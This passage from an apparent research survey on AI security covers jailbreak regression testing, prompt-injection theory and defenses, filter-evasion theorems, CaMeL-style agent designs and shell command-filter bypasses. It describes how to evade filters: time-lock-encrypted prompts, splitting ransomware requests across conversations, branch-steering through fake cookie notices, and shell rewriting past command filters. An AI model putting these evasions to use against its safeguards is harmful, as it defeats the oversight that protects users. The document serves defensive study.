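SpamAssassin's developers test for both kinds of error in what they call mass-checks. Volunteers sort their own mail by hand into spam and legitimate messages, then run the current and proposed rules on it. They send the project only a log of which rules matched which messages, so their mail stays private. The developers use the combined logs to see how much spam and how much legitimate mail each rule matches, and to decide how much weight to give it. Fresh mail keeps the test up to date but makes it less useful for checking whether an old trick would work again, because tricks that spammers have abandoned no longer appear in the mail.

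OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that when someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, makes a change and retests. The retest can establish an instance fix on the day of the repair. To find out whether the fix lasts, the developer has to archive the attack and run it on every later version, as with the regression test for SQL injection.

Once developers train a model on an archive of attacks, passing those attacks is little evidence that it can handle new ones, because it may have learned to recognize those particular texts. Failures are still informative, since they show that the model either never learned the response it was taught or has lost it. Developers can therefore use the same archive for training and for catching regressions, but they need separate attacks to estimate how often new ones succeed.

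The separate test attacks must differ enough from the training data. A random split can put near copies of an attack in both the training and test sets, as it did with families of Android malware. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing on about 7,000 exchanges from only those testers whose work had never gone into training. Even a well-separated test set becomes less useful as developers use it to make choices. In the same experiments, Cunningham and colleagues used the test results to choose the weights for two combined classifiers. Equal weights did almost as well, so this probably made little difference, but many such choices over several versions would make the scores too optimistic.

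Tests also become less useful when models pass nearly all of them. OpenAI replaced its standard tests for disallowed content with harder ones based on real conversations that its models had handled badly. It has also run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 to look for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, and continues to run automated attacks after release.

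Real traffic can reveal problems that prepared tests miss. Anthropic ran its final classifier system as a shadow deployment on a month of real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what the system would have blocked without blocking anything. This is a safe way to find a mistake like McAfee's before customers do. OpenAI takes past conversations with an old model and has the new model write its own last answer. It used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of cases, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and unsafe answers about mental health in 0.02%, down from 0.03%.

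Replaying old conversations with a new model is a good way to see how ordinary users will be affected, but it underestimates what an attacker can do. Any attacker in those conversations was responding to the old model, and would see different answers from the new one and try something else. Live monitoring can detect such changes in tactics, but only if someone notices that an attack has worked.

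### Regressions that developers have disclosed

Some recent models were easier to manipulate than the ones they replaced. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model was "somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7" in several settings where it acted as an agent, including against prompt injection. It was also better at refusing malicious requests, so a single safety score could have hidden the loss. Two months later, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, but some of that gain may only have reversed the earlier loss.

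OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 discloses a regression on graphic violence (which OpenAI calls "gore"). The share of acceptable answers to difficult requests fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for Sol, 60.0% for Terra and 58.5% for Luna. This test measures how well the models follow a content rule, not their resistance to a skilled attacker. Other categories had already declined in GPT-5.5. On extremism, the score fell from 100% for GPT-5.4 to 92.5% for GPT-5.5, then recovered only to 96.2% for Sol.

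These tests seem to be small. Every published gore score is consistent with a set of 65 conversations, in which case GPT-5.5 failed 13 and Sol failed 19. Whether that difference could be due to chance depends on how many conversations changed result in each direction. If Sol failed six that GPT-5.5 had passed and passed none that GPT-5.5 had failed, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 3% that a split that uneven would occur by chance. If those counts were seven and one, the probability would be about 7%, although the overall scores would be the same. OpenAI did make this kind of comparison for another model, GPT-5.5 Instant, using an exact McNemar test, and found significant changes from GPT-5.3 Instant only for gore and sexual content.

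Developers don't run every test on every update. For Claude Opus 4.1, a small update in August 2025, Anthropic ran a shortened set of safety tests to look for meaningful differences from Opus 4. Running fewer tests is a sensible way to save effort, but even small updates can cause negative flips, and a shorter set will miss more of them.

Outsiders have a harder time tracking regressions because they can't directly compare scores from successive system cards. OpenAI warns that its tests, grading and policies change, and that readers should generally compare only scores from the same table. It also merges and renames categories, and retests older models using their latest versions. Some developers publish too little to allow a comparison. VentureBeat noted that Google claimed increased resistance to prompt injection in its Gemini 3 card without giving absolute attack success rates, and that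 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card did not show how success rates changed with repeated attempts.

A model's name may not identify the version a developer tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. OpenAI's system card distinguishes the versions by month, but a user who reads that "GPT-5.6 Sol" resists an attack also needs to know which version they have.

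## Whether a permanent fix is impossible in principle

OpenAI expects to repeat its cycle of attack and retraining for years. In its post about Atlas, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two weeks earlier, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had given an argument for a similar conclusion:

1. A language model processes only tokens, the words and word fragments into which software divides text. It predicts each token from the ones before it.
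2. The model enforces no separation between tokens that are instructions and tokens that are data.
3. Developers can train the model to tell them apart or add a detector, but an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never be mitigated as SQL injection was by parameterized queries.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

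Both statements are hedged. David C writes that there is "a good chance" of no proper mitigation, and OpenAI compares the problem to scams but doesn't prove that a permanent fix is impossible. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in an essay quoted by Willison (2025), say that the problem "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", which leaves open the possibility that a different design could solve it.

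### Whether models can tell instructions from data

A model can treat some tokens differently from others, even though it processes only tokens. Schneier and Raghavan's claim that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" is too strong. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software around a modern chat model puts special tokens between messages, with a label such as "user" or "tool". An email or web page can't contain those special tokens, because the software converts the same characters into ordinary tokens if an attacker types them. A model with only two layers could therefore find the true source of any text by looking back to the last special token.

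Trained models don't reliably use role labels to identify who is speaking, however. In ordinary training conversations, the style of a message usually matches its label, so a model can identify the speaker from style and almost always be right. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used models' internal activity to measure which role they assigned to a text. When the style and the label disagreed, the assigned role mostly matched the style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

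Newer models have the same weakness. Edelman and colleagues gave six models malicious instructions, sometimes as the user and sometimes inside a tool result that imitated the user. The imitation was between 63% and 104% as effective as the real user message. Claude Opus 5 followed 28.6% of the instructions from the real user and 29.7% of those from the imitation. In the test, the attacker could insert any text, without the filtering that some tools apply.

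David C is therefore right that current models don't enforce the separation, but that is because of what they learned, not because of a limit on what a network can compute. Better training might fix it. In a small experiment, though, Edelman and colleagues trained a model to ignore text that imitated a user's style, and it became more vulnerable to text that imitated the formatting of a conversation.

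### Building the separation into the model

Some researchers have changed the model so that it doesn't have to learn where text came from. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and normally uses the same list whether the token comes from the user or a web page. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of tokens from data such as web pages by 90 degrees, which gives each one a mark the attacker can't remove. They trained six models this way without showing them any attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections and from 45% to 36% on another.

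These were static tests on single exchanges, so they provide little evidence about adaptive attackers. They do show that marking the data isn't enough, because the models still followed some of the instructions in the data even though every data token carried the mark.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, go further and reduce the influence of untrusted text. A language model has many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Their method gives each head a learned gate for each kind of text:

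share of attention = gate × e^score / the sum of gate × e^score over all tokens

The score measures how relevant a token is to the head, and the gate is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives equal scores to one token from the user and one from a web page. Without gates, each gets half the attention. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the web page's token gets about 9%. But if the attacker finds wording that makes e^score ten times larger for that token, its share rises back to half. The gates never reach 0, and they couldn't be 0 in every head, because the model has to read the page to summarize it.

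The method nevertheless did much better against adaptive attacks than earlier training did. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attackers against several versions of two open models. The table gives the success rate of the best attacker against each version.

| Model | No defense | SecAlign++, the training method behind MetaSecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
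| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The figures in the last column may be too low. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. Another attack, with full access to the model, reached a 50% success rate using about three times the computation it needed without the defense.

### Endless rewording

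Attackers can word an attack in infinitely many ways, but that doesn't by itself mean that one of them will work. Rewording helps only when the defense's decision depends on the wording, as it does with a learned defense. It doesn't help against a parameterized query, for example.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) present a theorem on whether a permanent fix is possible in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They require a model to make the same decisions about refusals and tools whenever two untrusted texts have the same meaning. Developers can train and test a model on only finitely many wordings, and nothing in an ordinary model forces it to treat a new wording the same way. Good results on the tested wordings therefore can't guarantee the same decisions on untested ones.

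That much is sound, but Pant and colleagues also conclude that the model must fail on some wording, which doesn't follow. A model that refused every request would treat all wordings alike, though it would be useless. The theorem also doesn't cover designs that enforce the separation, such as a separate program that decides which tools the model may use. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among these designs, but injections still worked on ASIDE models, so a design can fall outside the theorem and still be vulnerable.

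### When an agent has to rely on what strangers tell it

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a harder problem. Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions, such as those for installing a software package. Other tasks require it to believe outside facts. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and an attacker emails it to say that a supplier has changed banks. If the agent believes the email, it will send the supplier's money to the attacker, even if the email contains no instructions.

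*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a general argument that a permanent fix may be impossible. Whether an agent should pass on information or act on it depends on the context, and an attacker can supply a false context that makes a harmful action look legitimate. If the defender tightens the rules to prevent this, the agent will also refuse some legitimate requests. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code similarly relied on a misleading context.

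This is the strongest form of the argument against a permanent fix because it doesn't depend on how language models work. But it isn't a formal proof, and it applies only when the agent can't check the claim elsewhere. The agent in the example could call the supplier on a number it already had. The fix for SQL injection has a similar limit, since a parameterized query keeps a customer's name from becoming a command but doesn't establish that the name is true.

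### Cohen's proof about viruses

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that perfect detection is impossible for some problems. Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. It always gives an answer, and the answer is always right.
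2. Write a program, V, that contains a copy of D and uses it to examine V itself.
3. If D reports that V is a virus, V stops without doing anything. D was wrong, because V never spreads.
4. If D reports that V is harmless, V copies itself into other programs. D was wrong again.

Since D is wrong either way, no such detector can exist.

The proof rules out a detector that makes neither kind of error, but not one that catches every virus and wrongly blocks some harmless programs. Such a detector could flag anything it can't prove harmless, including V, which would then do nothing. A company that lets its computers run only approved programs uses roughly this approach. The theorem also doesn't show how often a good detector must fail on the programs people actually write. The antivirus scanners that missed a virus after one capital letter became lowercase had much simpler problems than the one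 Cohen described.

### Censoring what a model writes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, extend this reasoning to language models, which can write programs. They use Rice's theorem, a broader result than Cohen's. It shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do, so no filter can reliably judge every program a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

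Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result for outputs of limited length. Suppose a filter forbids some texts and permits others. Some reversible code can turn any forbidden text into a permitted one. If the model can apply any code the user describes, and the user can reverse it, then a permitted text may be an encoded version of a forbidden one. They require the filter to block any text that could hide a forbidden one this way. Since every text could, the filter must forbid everything or nothing.

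That requirement is very strict. Two people could agree that "the cat sat on the mat" stands for a page of bomb-making instructions, but then the agreement contains the instructions and the sentence adds almost nothing. To learn something new from the model, a user needs a general code, such as a cipher. A filter can block text that looks encrypted. A filter that also reads the user's request, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, may find the code there, but attackers can disguise the request as well.

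Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way around filters that needs no secret code. A user could request individually harmless parts of a ransomware program in separate conversations and then assemble them. A filter that judges one answer at a time can't stop this even if it never makes a mistake. They write that computer security often deals with such "unsolvable" problems, and they recommend its usual methods, such as access controls and monitoring users.

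### Hiding a request from a filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an encrypted request can look like an ordinary prompt, so a filter may not notice the encryption. The construction works only against filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Filters normally do, because one as slow as the model would be expensive.

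The method relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret primes to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the result of squaring *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. If the primes are 7 and 11, then *n* = 77. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The creator, who knows the primes, can divide that exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep only the remainder, 4, so the answer is 2^4, or 16. With huge primes and billions of squarings, this shortcut saves the creator an enormous amount of work, and nobody else can match its speed by using more computers.

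The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A small language model writes an innocent prompt. Such a model normally chooses each word partly at random, but here the attacker uses the digits from step 1 in place of random numbers. The prompt reads like any other that the small model writes.
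3. The filter can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.
4. The large model works backward from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any innocent prompt writer of this kind, there is some large model that no fast filter can protect. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, and it requires a large model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what they contain. Ball and colleagues call this behavior contrived but warn that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed equally artificial. In 2016, one such weakness in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network cost users more than $60 million.

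The theorem doesn't show that filters fail for commercial models, which aren't known to solve hidden puzzles. The result matters more if someone may have tampered with the model. In another version of the proof, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and even a filter that takes much longer to run can't detect the hidden request. Neither version covers defenses that use the model's internals, such as the first stage of Anthropic's final classifier system.

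Filtering a model's answers has a similar limit. Ball and colleagues show that a model's harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. This result applies only when harm is hard to recognize from the text, and they agree that filtering an easily recognized harmful answer, such as a plain recipe for a weapon, is trivial.

### Adversarial examples and the shape of the data

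Other results concern classifiers that small changes to an input can fool. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that such changes exist for certain kinds of data, however the developer trains the classifier. In the simplest case, every input is a point on a sphere in *n* dimensions. Choose a class whose region covers at most half of the sphere, and pick a random input from that class. The chance that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that moving it by at most ε would make it wrong, is at least

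1 − *V* × √(π/8) × e^(−(*n* − 1)ε²/2)

Here *V* measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, and 50 if their densest point is 50 times as dense as it would be under an even spread.

The result depends on the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip extending 0.1 radians (about six degrees) south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, the equivalent region covers more than 99.5%. So if a class takes up half of such a sphere, nearly all of its points are close to the boundary with another class.

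But this applies only if the data are spread out. With 1,000 dimensions and ε at 0.1, the formula guarantees nothing once *V* exceeds about 236. Real photographs are probably far more concentrated than that, since almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies a tiny part of the space, well separated from the others. It cites human vision as evidence that natural images may be like this. The proof doesn't generally provide a way to find the classifier. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) tested the geometric explanation on real datasets and concluded that it isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

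These theorems are even less relevant to prompt injection, because the attacker can rewrite the whole text and isn't limited to small changes. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) applies related geometry to defenses that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. If such a defense leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and a tiny change in the prompt never makes its output jump, then it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires further conditions. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that only block suspicious prompts.

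### Failures that are too rare or costly to matter

Most of these results concern whether any failure exists, but users care more about how hard it is to find one. People consider encryption secure even though some key always unlocks the file, because an attacker is very unlikely to guess it. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about ten trillion years.

A learned defense could in principle be secure in the same practical sense, but none has come close so far. An attacker with full access to the model reached 50% success against Heads of Security using at most about 6 × 10^16 arithmetic operations, which a leading AI chip can perform in about a minute at full speed. Cryptographers also have decades of failed attempts to find shortcuts as evidence that guessing is nearly the best an attacker can do, whereas attackers keep finding shortcuts against language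 models.

### What past failures predict

Adaptive attackers have broken nearly every defense they have studied, but that doesn't prove they will break the next one. People broke ciphers for centuries before cryptographers designed ones that have lasted. Mądry's adversarial training has also held up within its stated limits.

The record is still a good reason to doubt any new defense until outsiders have tried hard to break it and failed. But it can't show that every possible defense will fail, because it covers only the designs people have tried.

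### People can be manipulated too

Scammers can fool employees, so companies manage the risk by limiting what each person can do. A clerk may pay small invoices alone but need a second signature for large ones. OpenAI says it wants users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It also advises them to limit the agent's access to logged-in accounts and to review its confirmation requests.

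The comparison with employees is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection before using an agent at all, but it doesn't justify giving an agent the same freedom as an employee. An attacker can often practice on the same model from their own account, which a scammer can't do with an accountant, and a trick that works on one copy may work on all of them. An agent may also keep no memory of an attempted attack, whereas an employee who almost fell for a scam will probably warn colleagues. An agent therefore has to be much harder to fool than an employee, or have much narrower powers, to carry the same risk.

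### What remains of the argument

Of the four kinds of fix, the impossibility results count mainly against the guaranteed fix, and only when its defined set is as broad as "every text that could manipulate this agent". No amount of training and testing can establish a guarantee that broad. For agents that must act on what strangers tell them, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument suggests that no design can provide it unless the agent also refuses some legitimate work.

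Nobody has proved that attack success rates must stay high. A defense that keeps them below a very low limit, even against skilled attackers, remains possible, although no vendor has yet shown one for a general-purpose agent. Guaranteed fixes also remain possible for narrower sets of attacks, such as all image changes smaller than a certain size or all attempts to send data to an unapproved address.

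## What can be guaranteed, and for which part of the system

A guaranteed fix can apply to the model itself or to the ordinary software around it. A mathematical proof can show that no sufficiently small change to a given image will alter a classifier's answer, which is a guarantee about the model. Engineers can also build an agent that can't send data to an unapproved address, whatever text it reads, but that guarantee comes from the surrounding software, and the model may still be easy to fool.

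### Randomized smoothing

Mądry's adversarial training produced networks that withstood strong attacks, but it gave no proof of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for any image classifier. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer the classifier gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1.

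Suppose there are two possible answers, and the classifier gives one of them for at least a share *p* of all noisy copies, where *p* is more than half. Then no change to the original image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

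The proof works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues found the worst possible classifier for the defender and showed that a change of size *d* can lower the share of copies it classifies correctly to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) but no further. In the example, at least 68% of the copies keep the original answer after a change of size 0.4, and this guaranteed minimum falls to 50% at 0.64.

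The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. A budget of 0.64 lets an attacker change one value by 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 100 values by 16 each. Spread evenly over a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the budget allows a change of less than half a step per value. An attacker who could change every value in that picture by 8, as in Mądry's experiments, could make a change of size about 12.

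Even this small guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labeled 67% of images correctly, and for 49% it was both correct and provably stable against changes of up to 0.5. Extending the guarantee to changes of up to 3 required more noise, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%. The program also has to estimate *p*, which took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

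A certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. If a smoothed detector classifies a malicious file as harmless, the same calculation can certify that wrong answer as stable.

### Why a paragraph is harder to certify than a picture

A picture looks the same after a tiny change to its pixels, but text has no comparable measure of distance. "Pay this invoice" and "Do not pay this invoice" differ by two words and have opposite meanings, while two requests for the same payment may have no words in common.

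Certificates for language models therefore count changed characters or tokens. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the outcomes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its formal certificate, which covers attacks that add a suffix to a forbidden request and assumes that the suffix stops working whenever at least *k* of its characters change. If 80% of altered copies defeat an attack, at least half of ten copies will do so 99.4% of the time. But if a fluently worded attack survives most typos, so that only 40% of the copies defeat it, that probability drops to 37%.

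*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that SmoothLLM's assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. It uses the weaker assumption that an attack fails with at least a certain probability, and bases its numbers on measurements of two known attack methods. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on future attacks behaving like the measured ones, which makes it closer to a rate fix.

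*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that deletes random parts of the input instead of altering characters. Its certificate covers every variant of the input that changes up to a set number of tokens. In tests on Llama-3, the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, with 94.1% utility on harmless requests. The proof does not guarantee the 1.2% rate, which was measured in those tests. Rewording a paragraph can also easily change more tokens than such a certificate allows.

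### How CaMeL handles an email

Another approach is to assume that an attacker will fool the model and to limit what can happen next. Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a design for agents that use tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

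1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and must answer in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin. The email came from outside, so the address taken from it counts as untrusted too.
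4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. In this case, the reminder may go without further questions only to a trusted address. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

If the email tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does. If the email instead gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the program would run as planned but write to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues had noticed this weakness in an earlier design by Willison, which separated the two models but did not track where data came from. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to address it.

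As with a parameterized query, software fixes the structure of the operation before the outside text arrives. The guarantee is that nothing an outsider writes can cause an action that is outside the plan or that a policy forbids.

### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's output is accurate. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the email's author may be able to make the summary false. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. With a fixed plan, an injection in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

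The guarantee also depends on the user's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the design for trusting the initial prompt, which may contain text the user copied from elsewhere. It also warns of side channels, where an outsider infers private data from observable behavior such as how many requests the program makes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that would carry out any instruction with any tool, so without policies, whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

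In another part of that test, 138 of 141 attacks also succeeded against CaMeL with policies off, but none did with policies on. Someone has to write those policies and keep them up to date, though, and Willison admits to having trouble with such rules himself after two decades in application security. A strict policy also produces more requests for approval, and people who approve nearly all of them, as Claude Code's users did, may not notice one they should reject.

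Some cases remain unsolved even when the policies work as intended. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that four independently built systems have trouble with the same few cases, including a payment whose details come from a document. It calls this the semantic limit of defenses that track data. A label can show that a bill came from outside, but not whether the user owes the money.

### Steering an agent that has to look at the screen

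Fixed plans are harder to use for agents that click and type on a screen, because a planner can't know in advance what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with about five for CaMeL's office tasks. The system completed 31 of 109 tasks on its first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts.

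Nobody can add an action to such a plan, but an attacker can affect which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site while following its plan. In a follow-up, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried 74 attacks of this type. The attacks succeeded 67 times against an ordinary agent and 65 times against the one with the fixed plan, even though the plan's guarantee held throughout.

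Zingrillo and colleagues responded with COBRA, which limits each branch separately. The same click might open a preview or confirm a bank transfer, so COBRA checks the web request that results from the click, including where it goes and, when COBRA has an approved description of the site, the values it contains. It blocked all the attacks in the new benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. Across four older benchmarks, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. COBRA's guarantee holds only if the limits on each branch, which a language model writes, match what the user authorized.

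### The cost in completed tasks

*AgentDojo*, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues ran their search attacks, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026), using GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, also measured an attack success rate of zero against CaMeL, and found that the agent completed less than half as many tasks with CaMeL as it did undefended.

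Both results come from developers of competing designs, and the SecureClaw comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's code. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found much the same when they compared ten defenses against an adaptive attacker. CaMeL gave the best protection overall and cost the most usefulness on four of five models. (Ma and colleagues had also developed one of the other nine.)

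The fixed plan probably doesn't explain all the tasks these agents fail. According to *Trident* (2026), only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on outside data for their next step, so an agent that failed all 20 could still complete 77. *SPA* (2026) tested a similar design with and without labels, and its results suggest that enforcing the labels is another cause. Enforcement stopped the only four attacks that had worked, but it lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. About half of all runs ended because a check blocked outside data from being used in a sensitive action. Many of those runs were presumably honest requests, such as paying the amount on a bill.

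Everyday work may depend on outside data more than AgentDojo's tasks do. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defenses on 60 open-ended tasks in which some of the outside instructions were helpful. Designs that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness. The detectors Protect AI and PIGuard lost nearly all of theirs because they had trouble telling helpful instructions from malicious ones. Switching from a guarantee to a detector therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more useful.

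Other designs give up less usefulness. Progent, which restricts an agent's tools to what the request seems to need, completed 59 of the 97 tasks in the SecureClaw comparison, but at least 20 attacks got through. *SPIDES* (2026), which tracks data in browser agents, completed 92.0% to 98.7% of the tasks that depended on outside data, though there were only 15 such tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that uses it. This could reduce interruptions, but a user can still vouch for a forged bill.

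### Agents that do less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six design patterns for doing so. In all six, an attacker can't use text from an untrusted source to trigger a harmful action of their choosing.

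| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. | Nothing through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text. | Change the content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Cause a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
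| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planning model uses the results without reading them. | Falsify the results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it runs, as in CaMeL. | Falsify data the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. | Influence the step before the deletion, such as a database search |

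The map-reduce pattern would solve most of the recruiter's problem from the first section. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience, and ordinary software ranks the forms. A hidden line in a CV can still make the model exaggerate that candidate's experience, which the candidate could also have done in plain text. But it can't lower a rival's score or approve anyone for interview. The recruiter, however, has to choose the criteria in advance and can't ask the system which candidate seems most interesting.

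Coding agents lose more usefulness. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the agent receives only a formal description of outside code, with method names limited to, for example, 30 characters. It can't read the documentation or examples, which are often what a programmer needs most.

Even within one agent, some requests are much riskier than others. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Without a defense, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything and 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Three system-level defenses kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. But on the vaguest requests, two of them often did this by allowing only read-only tools, which also prevented the agent from making any changes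 for the user.

### GuardFall and the limits of command filters

A deterministic rule can still be only a heuristic defense. Many coding agents run commands on the user's computer through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Some agents first check each command against a list of dangerous patterns. But the shell rewrites a command before running it, so the text that passes this check may not be what the computer executes. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of eleven popular open-source agents, found that attackers could exploit this mismatch. It is a new version of an old problem in network security, where monitors and target computers reassemble packets differently.

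Only five of the ten exploitable agents in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) had a command filter, though the article reported that the flaw lets attackers bypass the agents' filters. Three of the filters checked the command's raw text. The other two first split the command into parts, roughly as the shell does, which closed some of the gaps. The remaining five agents either relied on the user to approve commands or ran them in a container (a disposable, isolated environment), and users could turn these protections off. The attacks also needed a model that would write the harmful command and, in most cases, a setting that let the command run without approval.

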